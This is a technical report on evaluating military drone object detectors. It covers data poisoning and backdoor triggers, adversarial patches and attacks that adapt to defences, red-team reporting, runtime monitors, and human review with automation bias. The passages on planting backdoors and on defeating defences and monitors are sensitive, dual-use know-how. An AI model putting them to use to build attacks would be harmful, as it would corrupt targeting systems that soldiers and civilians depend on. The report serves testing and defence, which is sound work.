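Data poisoning means altering training images or their labels so that the detector learns a mistake. Careless poisoning lowers recall everywhere, which an ordinary test will catch. Poisoning that plants a backdoor is harder to find, because the detector works normally until a particular marking, the trigger, appears in the image. The independent test set will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so a detector with a backdoor can pass every test of recall and false reports.

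The risk grows with the number of people who handle the data. Military developers now use shared libraries of combat footage, large labelling workforces and public models trained by strangers. Random checks give limited protection. If inspectors examine 3,000 random frames from a library of 5 million and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule puts the corrupted share below 0.1%, which still allows up to 5,000 corrupted frames. That could be enough if they all train the detector to ignore the same marking.

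To evaluate protection against poisoning, testers can corrupt a small, known share of a copy of the training data and train a detector on it. They then measure recall on ordinary images, the error rate when the trigger is present, and the share of corrupted images that the developer's checks find. The results apply only to the kinds of corruption they tried. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes screening for poisoning in military object detection with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. A picture that such a network rebuilds badly is generally unusual and worth checking, but it may only show a rare vehicle.

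Supply-chain controls are probably more dependable. Developers should record where each image and label came from, and testers should get their images through a separate route so that one intruder cannot corrupt both the training and test sets. A digital signature on the model file shows that the drone carries the file the testers approved, but not that the file was free of backdoors.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

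Training on varied examples is the most direct defence against misleading patterns. ARMOR puts random patterns on the cars during training and blacks out the background for part of training, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on pictures of people. Retraining some of them on a large, varied collection of patterns raised average precision by about 15 points. The gain was uneven for types of pattern missing from the collection. Against one such type, average precision rose from 4% to 71% with one defence, but only from 18% to 22% with another.

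Checking an object's motion and surroundings helps against decoys, because an inflatable tank does not drive or leave tracks. Real tanks also park, however, so discarding all stationary objects would lower recall. The enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, as the ground patterns in Woo and Lee's digital trials show. Adding a second type of sensor helps because the enemy must deceive both at once, but not if a single measure, such as dense smoke, defeats both.

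The main objection to defences against optimised patterns is that they often fail once the attacker learns about them. Zheng and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of each defence and found that the attackers could get past many of them. One defence, PAD, held up well, but it needs about 30 seconds per image, and a camera at 30 frames per second records 900 more in that time. In the printed tests it also tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex model that makes an attack hard to compute. If so, a better method of computing attacks could defeat it.

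Attackers face constraints too. A printed pattern has to work on many vehicles, from many heights and angles, without further adjustment. In a digital test by Shrestha and colleagues on 24 pictures, patterns fitted to individual pictures defeated the pixel-labelling model in all 24, whereas a single printable pattern meant for every vehicle did so in 42%. A defence can also reduce the damage without preventing it. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of attacking the defence ARMOR with full knowledge of it, and the most effective reduced average confidence to 0.48. With the other defences they tested, average confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, even though the attacker had optimised the pattern against the underlying detector and not against each added defence.

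This reply supports using defences, but they still need testing, because an average of 0.48 is just below the usual threshold. Defences can also lower the detector's confidence when nobody is attacking. In a test with moving toy cars and no pattern, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector that had only been retrained on local images. Testers should therefore repeat the ordinary tests of recall and false reports with every defence switched on.

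### What a red-team result supports

A red team is a group of testers who play the opponent. Its report should state what the team knew about the system, how long it worked, how many attempts it made, and whether it attacked digital images or real scenes. It should also give the distances and angles tested, the results for an ordinary pattern or an unhidden vehicle for comparison, and the change in recall or false reports at the sending threshold the forces will use.

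One attack that works repeatably in a real scene, with a suitable control, is enough to establish a weakness. Failing to find such an attack is much weaker evidence that the detector is robust. If a team with a copy of the detector spends six weeks without finding a working pattern, this shows only that the attack is hard for that team with those resources. No formula converts that result into a limit on what a better-funded team could do. The 13.3% limit from the die-cast vehicles, for example, applies only to the decal tested, not to the best decal someone could design.

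A red team's success rate does not predict the error rate in the field, because that depends on how often the enemy uses the same trick. Nobody can estimate that frequency from test data, so red-team results should not be combined with ordinary test results in a weighted average. They are more useful for comparing two detectors that the same team attacked for the same length of time, or for deciding which vehicles and distances to exclude from the operating envelope.

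Developers will want to train the system on whatever the red team finds, so the team has to make new attacks on the retrained version, with full knowledge of the changes.

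## Checks between the detector and the radio link

A detection that passes the sending threshold is only one box in one frame. Before the system transmits a report, it can compare the box with other frames, a map, a second sensor and the detector's training images. Each check removes some false reports and usually some valid ones.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
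| Several frames | Detections at one place in successive frames | Confirmed or not | A lasting lookalike appears in every frame |
| Tracking | Boxes from successive frames | One track per object, with position and speed | Two vehicles swap tracks, or a track continues after its vehicle has gone |
| Size and speed | Box size, distance, movement | Plausible or not | A wrong distance makes a real tank seem too small |
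| Permitted area | Position, its uncertainty, a map | Inside, outside or too close to tell | The position is wrong or the map is out of date |
| Second sensor | Detections from, say, a thermal camera | Agreement or disagreement | Smoke blinds both sensors, or they are misaligned |
| Unfamiliar input | The image, or the detector's internal signals | A score for how unusual the input is | Unknown objects that resemble known ones pass |
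| Withholding or marking | Results of the other checks | A report, a marked report or nothing | Recipients overlook the mark, or take silence for an empty field |

The losses from each check add up. If five checks each pass 97% of valid detections, and their errors are unrelated, only 86% get through all five. Even if the detector found every vehicle, the system would then fall short of the example requirement of 90% recall.

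### Confirmation over several frames

The simplest check requires the detector to find the same object in, for example, at least three of five successive frames. Suppose it marks a real tank in 80% of frames and a given non-target in 1%, and that the frames are independent. There are ten ways to choose three frames out of five, and five ways to choose four:

false rate = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.001%

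recall = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

The rule seems to improve both figures, but this depends on how well the detector does in single frames. The table also includes a harder case, such as a distant tank that the detector marks in only 30% of frames.

| Rule | False rate | Recall, clear tank | Recall, difficult tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Two of five | 0.1% | 99% | 47% |
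| Three of five | 0.001% | 94% | 16% |
| Five of five | 0.00000001% | 33% | 0.2% |

The three-of-five rule raises recall when the detector finds the tank in more than half of the frames and lowers it when the detector finds it in fewer than half, so it widens the gap between easy and difficult conditions. Any object that stays in view, whether a tank or a rock, has repeated chances to pass the rule. At 30 frames per second, a rock that triggers the detector in a random 1% of frames would still pass about 0.6 times an hour.

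The bigger problem is that frames are not independent. Suppose one false detection in ten comes from a lasting lookalike, such as a boiler that resembles a tank in every frame. These lookalikes account for 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of non-targets, and they pass no matter how many frames the rule requires. The false rate therefore cannot fall below about 0.1%, a hundred times the calculated 0.001%. In the earlier example with 9,950 non-targets, this means about ten false reports per mission instead of 0.1.

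Misses can also persist from frame to frame. If half of the missed detections come from tanks hidden in every frame, recall rises to 89% instead of 94%. Spacing the frames several seconds apart helps, especially if the drone has moved and its camera captures the object from a new angle, but it uses part of the 10 seconds that the example requirement allows.

### Tracks, sizes and speeds

When the detector loses a vehicle for a few frames, a tracker fills the gap with predicted positions. If a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h stops just as the detector loses it, the predicted position is 22 metres off after two seconds, which exceeds the example limit of 20 metres. A report should therefore use the position and time of the last real detection, or mark the position as predicted.

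A size check converts the box's length from pixels to metres. With the example camera, each pixel spans 55 centimetres at 2 km, so a box 40 pixels long corresponds to a 22-metre object, which is too long for a tank. But two tanks parked nose to tail can produce such a box, and a half-hidden tank can produce one that is too short.

The size check also needs a distance obtained without assuming the object's size. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish company Scaleout's account of its drone software, describes estimating distance from an object's known dimensions and its size in the image. Using that distance to check the object's size is circular, because the calculation already assumes the size. If the detector labels a 4.5-metre car at 1,000 metres as a 7-metre tank, this method will place it at about 1,560 metres, and its calculated size will match the tank's.

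Speed checks need several frames. If the box around a parked tank 2 km away shifts by one pixel between two frames, the tank appears to be moving at about 59 km/h. Measured over a full second, the same shift gives only 2 km/h.

### Areas and second sensors

An area check compares the reported position with zones that people have drawn on a map. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone selected its own target in a test but relied on such a map. An area check limits where a mistake can happen, but it adds no evidence that the detector has identified the object correctly. Civilians may also have entered a zone since it was drawn.

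Near a boundary, the check has to allow for position error. If the error across the boundary has a standard deviation of 20 metres, an object that seems to be 20 metres inside has a 16% chance of being outside. Requiring a margin of 33 metres reduces this to 5%.

A second sensor can reduce either false detections or missed targets, depending on how the system combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a visible-light camera and a thermal camera each have 80% recall and a 1% false rate, with independent errors. Requiring both to agree cuts the false rate to 0.01% but also cuts recall to 64%. Accepting a detection from either raises recall to 96% but also raises the false rate to about 2%. A supplier should not quote the false rate of one arrangement alongside the recall of the other. In practice the errors are rarely independent, since a hot metal shed can mislead both cameras.

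*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes similar checks for an EU project on vehicles and drones. One uses infrared as a fallback for an ordinary camera. Another compares the detector's boxes with the output of a program that labels every pixel. The second check needs no extra sensor, but both programs work from the same picture, so blur and glare in it affect both.

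Extra sensors also have drawbacks. Borzyszkowski, Andersson and colleagues (2025) avoided them on a Finnish military vehicle because combining sensors adds expense, synchronisation problems and possible malfunctions (*Image partitioning with windowed and panoramic configuration for passive 360-degree camera*). Radar and laser sensors also emit signals that an enemy can detect.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

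A detector trained on a few classes can give a high score to an object that belongs to none of them. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a detector labelling a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. Their monitor measures how far the detector's internal numbers for the area inside a box are from the typical numbers for each known class.

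Small boxes and boxes cut off by the image edge naturally give different numbers, so the monitor ranks each box only against known objects of similar size and edge contact. On one collection of everyday pictures, a single limit for all boxes that kept 95% of known objects also let through 80% of unknown ones on average. Ranking by group reduced this to 37%. Across four pairings of image collections, 14% to 44% of unknown objects still passed.

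The monitor would help but would not be sufficient in the base-rate example, in which the detector sends 45 true and 100 false reports. If it caught false reports as often as it caught unknown objects in the study, it would let through about 43 true reports and 14 to 44 false ones. Precision would rise from 31% to between 49% and 75%, still far below 95%.

Battlefield confusions may be harder than that. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a critique of the usual tests for such monitors, finds that unknown objects resembling a known class are the easiest to mistake for it. Lee and colleagues' monitor let through a zebra that resembled a horse, and an armoured ambulance resembles a personnel carrier even more closely. The monitor was also weakest on the smallest boxes in one of the two main collections, so it may also do poorly on distant tanks.

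Other monitors check the whole image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a program that finds runways for landing aircraft. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was within its operating conditions. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, disorder and edge content with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual signals inside the detector. The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and an image counted as an error if it had any false or missed detection. The last column below follows from their figures.

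| Monitor | Errors caught per 100 images | Good images rejected per 100 | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar picture | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Detector's signals | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate of the remaining images fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework and conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

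The picture-based monitor caught almost all errors in images with heavy artificial fog, but it rejected about 95% of those images, which in effect switched the detector off. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 6.0 of the 38.6 errors per 100 images. A buyer should therefore ask for a monitor's results in each condition, including the share of good images it rejects.

Missed objects are even harder to catch, because the detector draws no box to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor meant to flag frames in which a driving system has missed a road user. The system used lidar, a laser scanner, instead of a camera. The monitor reads the detector's internal signals over four frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without one, compared with 82% for a single-frame version. At a setting that caught half of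 the frames with a miss, about one alarm in four was right.

The detector's confidence did worse than chance at this task, probably because frames with more objects contain both more misses and higher top scores. A high score for one tank therefore does not indicate that the system has found the others.

### Withholding and marking

After the checks, the system can send the report, send it marked as uncertain, or withhold it. Withholding is appropriate when the detection contradicts firm evidence, such as when a reliable distance measurement implies that a "tank" is 22 metres long. If a doubt is merely unresolved, for example because the thermal camera had no view of the object, the report can be sent with a mark, provided that a person has time to examine marked reports. The mark should give the reason, because "position uncertain" and "unfamiliar object" need different follow-up.

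If a monitor rejects nearly every frame in fog, the recipient gets no reports and may conclude that the ground is empty. The system should send a short status message when it leaves its operating envelope, and another when it returns.

When a camera image is unusual, a reporting system could also lower the report's stated probability instead of blocking the report. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a model that continuously estimates the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the runway's centre line. One of its inputs is a flag for unusual camera images, so a strange image lowers confidence in the position estimate without stopping the estimate. Testers of a reporting system would need labelled examples of unusual images to check that the lowered probability was right.

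### Testing the chain on its own hardware

The Finnish vehicle shows how much a model's test results can differ from the whole system's. Borzyszkowski and colleagues mounted a cheap 360-degree camera on Laykka, an expendable unmanned ground vehicle, to recognise two combat vehicles, the CV90 and the BMP-2. Software turns the round image into a panorama 2,255 pixels wide, but the detectors accept only images of 640 by 640 pixels. One configuration shrinks the whole panorama, which reduces a vehicle's width in pixels by a factor of 3.5. The other cuts the panorama into overlapping windows at full resolution.

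The team labelled 7,323 images and tested three detectors in both configurations. The table shows each detector's average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and the share of CV90s it labelled as BMP-2s.

| Detector | Precision, panorama | Precision, windows | CV90 taken for BMP-2, panorama | CV90 taken for BMP-2, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet D1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 33% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.47 | 0.50 | 31% | 28% |
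| SSD | 0.53 | 0.51 | 38% | 36% |

Windows greatly improved EfficientDet's average precision, slightly improved Faster R-CNN's and slightly lowered SSD's. For vehicles smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, no detector scored above 0.151 in either configuration. The team cropped the windowed training images around a vehicle. If it cropped the test images the same way, the scores leave out false detections in empty windows, which make up most windows in the field.

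EfficientDet had the best score, but the team did not use it in the field demonstration. Some models ran too slowly on the vehicle's computer or could not detect the target consistently in winter, so the team chose Faster R-CNN with windows, which it judged least likely to fail. In snowy woodland, the vehicle correctly ignored a CV90 and approached a BMP-2. The team repeated the procedure several times.

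The team recorded no comparative performance figures in the field, so the demonstration cannot show how often the chosen detector confuses the CV90 with the BMP-2. In the offline test, it labelled 28% of CV90s as BMP-2s. The system locks on only after five consecutive frames with at least 85% confidence. If the confusions were independent between frames, this rule would remove nearly all of them, even without the confidence limit. But a CV90 that looks like a BMP-2 from a particular angle could meet the threshold in all five frames.

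Several changes between the laboratory and the field can turn a correct detection into an invalid report or a miss:

- **Model compression.** Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster on a small computer. This shifts the scores slightly, and a detection that falls from 0.81 to 0.79 disappears if the threshold is 0.80. Testers should calibrate and test the compressed version.
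- **Dropped frames.** If the computer skips two frames out of every five, a three-of-five rule needs a detection in all three that remain. Recall for the clear tank falls from 94% to 51%.
- **Clock error.** If the camera turns at 10 degrees per second and its clock differs from the pointing sensor's by 50 milliseconds, the system uses a direction that is half a degree off.
- **Position error.** At 2 km, half a degree sideways moves the reported position by about 17 metres. For a drone 300 metres above flat ground, half a degree up or down moves it by about 120 metres.

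Averaging over many frames reduces random position errors. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5% in single frames and a combined estimate within 1 to 2 metres of the true position, after tests in the Swedish winter. The company does not say how many trials it ran. Averaging cannot remove an error that all frames share, such as one from a camera mounted half a degree off. A drone's own sensors may lack absolute accuracy, so BAE Systems and the satellite-imagery company Vantor sell software that corrects drone video before analysts use it, according to Defence Industry Europe's *BAE Systems and Vantor unveil high-accuracy drone targeting capability*.

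Poor sensor data can also make a model fail before any later check matters. In *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) found this with military sonar images. A full test therefore starts with light entering the real camera and ends with the message on the recipient's screen. It should last as long as a mission, because small computers may slow down when they get hot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, data flow and processing delay during use, as well as the model's output.

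### What to send and what to keep

A recipient can only judge a report from the information it contains. Besides the class, it should carry at least the following:

| Content | Reason |
|---|---|
| Time of the frame | The report may have waited for a radio link |
| Position and its uncertainty | An error of 10 metres and one of 150 metres allow different uses |
| Image crop | The recipient may recognise a wreck or an ambulance |
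| Score and any warning marks | They show how strong the evidence was and which checks raised doubts |
| Model version | Test results apply to one version, and errors should be traceable to it |

The records that Scaleout describes contain the class, bounding box, confidence and time. When the radio link fails, the drone stores the records and sends them later. This prevents loss, but an hour-old report can look new if the recipient's display sorts messages by arrival time.

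An uncompressed black-and-white crop of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 4 kilobytes, eight times as much as a 500-byte report. On a poor link, the system could send the text first and the crop when capacity allows.

Information can also get lost between systems. If the receiving format has no field for position uncertainty, that information is dropped and the point on the map looks exact. Assured Intent Messaging, Dstl's targeting standard, is meant to avoid errors from converting between formats. It also saves radio capacity by sending each message only to the systems that subscribe to it. In a live trial in Texas in March 2026 with ten supplier teams, one operator used the standard to control several sensors, vehicles and weapons. However, a shared format does not prevent false reports from being delivered.

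The system should also keep a log of the detections it suppressed, with the score, an image crop and the check that rejected each one. Without this log, testers can't tell whether the area check removed false reports or real tanks. They can also label a sample from the log and try a different rule without another flight. At ten suppressed detections per frame, a four-hour mission would produce about 18 gigabytes of uncompressed 4-kilobyte crops, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

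The log contains nothing about vehicles that the detector never marked, so testers still need some complete video. The log and the video should both be encrypted, because an enemy who captured the drone could use them to learn which vehicles the detector misses.

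## Human review of reported detections

Many armed forces expect a person to catch the mistakes that remain after the system's own checks. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for NATO commanders, lists "human-in-the-loop oversight" among the safeguards against errors such as misidentified targets. A reviewer can remove many false reports, but the number depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time the reviewer has and how often the system is right.

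### What a reviewer can add

In the base-rate example, the detector sends 145 reports, of which 45 are true. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of the true reports and rejects 90% of the false ones:

true reports passed = 0.95 × 45 ≈ 43

false reports passed = 0.10 × 100 = 10

precision = 43 ÷ (43 + 10) ≈ 81%

Review raises precision from 31% to 81%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to reject nearly 98% of the false reports. Recall falls from 90% to 86% because the reviewer wrongly rejects about two valid reports. Review cannot recover the five vehicles that the detector missed, because the reviewer sees only reported detections.

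The table shows how the result changes under less favourable conditions. The reviewers' error rates are invented.

| Review | True reports passed | False reports passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 31% | 90% |
| Good view, enough time | 43 | 10 | 81% | 86% |
| Image crop only: passes 90% of true reports, rejects 60% of false ones | 41 | 40 | 50% | 81% |
| 30 of the false reports also fool the reviewer | 43 | 31 | 58% | 86% |
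| Time for one report in three, the rest go out unchecked | 44 | 70 | 39% | 89% |
| Time for one report in three, the rest never go out | 14 | 3 | 81% | 29% |

A 64-by-64-pixel crop from the example camera covers about 35 metres across at 2 km, so it may leave out the scrapyard around a wreck. It also can't show whether the coordinates are right.

In the fourth row, 30 of the false reports are lookalikes, such as a boiler shaped like a tank. The reviewer rejects only 20% of these, but 90% of the other false reports. A second reviewer who looks at the same cropped image will probably accept the same lookalikes.

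The last two rows are about workload. If one drone sends 145 reports in four hours, the reviewer has about 100 seconds for each. With five such drones, a report arrives every 20 seconds, and a reviewer who needs a minute per report can check only a third of them. A reviewer who instead spent 20 seconds on every report would probably be less accurate on all of them.

### Too much trust and too little

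Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer may accept a false report because the machine sent it, or overlook a vehicle because the machine did not mark it. The opposite problem, disuse, is rejecting or ignoring correct output.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both tendencies with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When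 the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was the more common problem. This figure is probably much too high. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject nearly all of it to reach 45%. The count seems to include trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. The measure of automation bias, in contrast, is an undercount because it leaves out cases where the participant and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

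Participants also gave an answer before they saw any advice. Someone reviewing detection reports normally sees the machine's box and label first, which makes an independent judgement harder. The experiment is fair evidence that the cadets were less easily misled than the civilians, but its rates should not be used in calculations about battlefield reviewers.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, used a task much closer to real work. Thirty-six trained American service members searched sonar images of the sea floor for a particular type of object. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each of these cues. While still rested, the operators accepted about 27% of the false cues and rejected about 22% of the correct ones. They found 79.4% of the targets with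 the software and 78.7% without it, so the software did not measurably increase the share of targets found.

If reviewers treated the 145 camera reports the same way, they would pass about 35 true and 27 false ones. Precision would be 57% instead of 81%, and recall would fall to 70%. This is a rough illustration, because sonar images are very different from drone video and each session had only five targets of the main type.

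The operators repeated the task after about 24 hours awake. They still found about 79% of the targets, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. A tired reviewer's confidence is therefore weaker evidence that a report is correct, even if the reviewer still finds as many targets.

False alarms can also cause disuse. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which operators responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when the system raised many false alarms. Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust, so a reviewer may distrust a detector that labels a barn as a tank even if it is excellent at detecting distant vehicles. Disuse can be as deadly as overreliance. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship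 USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Adding an explanation to each report can increase reviewers' overreliance on the system instead of reducing it. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports that five drone experts wrongly accepted that a person was present in a scene, and that explanations made such overreliance worse.

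### When errors are rare

As a detector improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to find, and their attention tends to drift. Suppose 95 of 100 reports are true, and the reviewer passes 95% of the true reports and rejects 90% of the false ones. The review then removes four or five false reports and about five true ones. If boredom lowers the rejection rate for false reports to 40%, the review removes only two of them and still loses about five true ones. Precision then rises only from 95% without review to 97% with it, and the buyer may reasonably ask whether the review is worthwhile.

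The evidence for this effect is decent but uneven. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more errors of overreliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with the most transparent aid caught fewer of its wrong recommendations when it was more reliable, but reliability made no clear difference across all participants.

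Rare targets cause a related problem, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop searching too early. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people searching for rare cancers relied too heavily on the computer's marks. Wrong marks led to more false alarms than no marks. Participants missed 21% of cancers when the software presented the marks one way and 32% when it presented them another way. A change to the reviewer's screen can therefore change the system's error rates even if the detector stays the same.

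### Testing people and machines together

Tests of the model alone cannot measure any of this. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of military AI models reveal little about how people use a system under stress, time pressure and a chain of command.

A joint test needs three conditions on comparable scenes: people search the video without the detector, the detector works without people, and people review the detector's reports. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people matched faces with an algorithm's help. They did better than they had alone but worse than the algorithm would have done by itself, because they overturned its correct decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. A test that left out the algorithm's own score would have shown only the improvement. Maven's well-known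 comparison with analysts scored people and software separately but not as a team.

Smith and colleagues' two measures are a good basis for scoring the review itself:

misuse = false reports accepted ÷ false reports seen

disuse = true reports rejected ÷ true reports seen

Testers should also record the time per report and the number of vehicles that both the detector and the reviewer missed. They should vary how often the detector is wrong, too. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had two groups look for mines in sonar images without an aid, with an aid at a lower false-alarm rate, and with an aid at a higher one. They told only one group about the change. The same design would show whether reviewers adjust when the detector is used on more difficult terrain.

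The participants in a test of human review should be the soldiers who will do the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker among experts doing their own kind of work. This is encouraging for trained analysts, but they still need to take the test during a full shift, with the usual number of drones and radio calls.

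The system may produce too few false reports for testers to measure how often reviewers miss them, so testers add reports they know are false, such as ambulances labelled as armoured vehicles. If reviewers accept 6 of 60 added reports, the measured miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. The interval is wider if only a few people reviewed the 60 reports, because one careless reviewer can account for most of the errors.

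Inserting false reports frequently also keeps reviewers unusually alert. If one report in 100 is false in the field, inserting 60 false reports at that rate takes 6,000 reports, or 50 hours of review at 30 seconds each. Making one report in five false cuts this to less than three hours but probably overstates how well reviewers perform in the field. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test at the higher rate and a few long shifts at the field rate, and report the results separately.

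### The dispute over speed

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington that considered whether reviewers have enough time. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

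The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems can notice a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm, and said that this person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this requirement does not specify a minimum review time or an error rate that a tester could check.

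The pace of the war in Iran made the hearing urgent. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before. Claims about review times need to be based on actual records. Kahn and colleagues, for example, think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge each recommendation from the Lavender system were probably incorrect.

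Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that a large war could produce thousands of detections in a short time, far more than analysts can inspect. While reports wait for review, the enemy can move or attack. Their proposed software would let high-confidence detections skip re-inspection when the commander accepts more risk, but a person would still authorise every attack. They add that people also make mistakes, especially in intense combat.

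Labour savings and speed support the case for AI targeting. Kahn and colleagues write that, with Maven, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Task & Purpose reports that the retired general Joseph Votel favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Neither point shows how often the faster process is wrong. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

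The queue is a real problem, and reviewing every detection equally is probably a poor use of analysts. But Lowrance and colleagues' solution depends on calibrated confidence scores. Under their scheme, most errors from the US Air Force's overconfident experimental program would have skipped review. The person at the last step might also assume somebody had already checked the image. A unit that adopts the scheme should have analysts inspect a random sample of the detections that skipped review. Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts also check some images without cues from the AI, to find targets it missed.

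### What is known about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab came up often in this debate. A preliminary American finding confirmed that US forces had carried it out, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), but the role of AI is much less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October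 that he believed a human had probably made the final decision.

Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings displayed by the targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the software flagged the problem and people overrode it, which is closer to disuse than to automation bias. Disuse and automation bias could both have occurred in the same strike.

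As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Public evidence does not show who reviewed the target, what they saw or how long they had, and none of these reports attributes the strike to a camera detector misreading an image. The case therefore provides no error rate for detectors or reviewers, but it suggests that a person's approval is a weak safeguard when the records used to choose a target are years out of date.

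When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. Better records would make such cases easier to resolve. A reporting system should log what each reviewer saw, which warnings were on the screen, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided.

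## Retraining and monitoring after fielding

The decision to field a system is based on tests of one model with one camera in stated conditions. The model, camera and conditions all change once soldiers start using the system, so the test results no longer describe the system in use.

### Why evidence expires

A detector's recall can fall after fielding, even if the detector itself stays the same, because targets and terrain change. Crews weld cages onto tanks, leaves fall, and shelling flattens villages. Suppose a detector finds 92% of ordinary tanks and 60% of tanks with cages. If 5% of tanks have cages, overall recall is about 90%. If half of them do, it is 76%. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. How long a detector stays reliable depends on how fast the enemy and the landscape change, so a list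 of events that trigger new tests is more useful than a fixed expiry date.

*JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive that covers object detection in surveillance, requires teams to demonstrate performance again after substantive changes to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system. A new camera warrants retesting at least as much, because it alters every image. The US Department of Defense notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a detector retrained on the same images is still a new, untested model.

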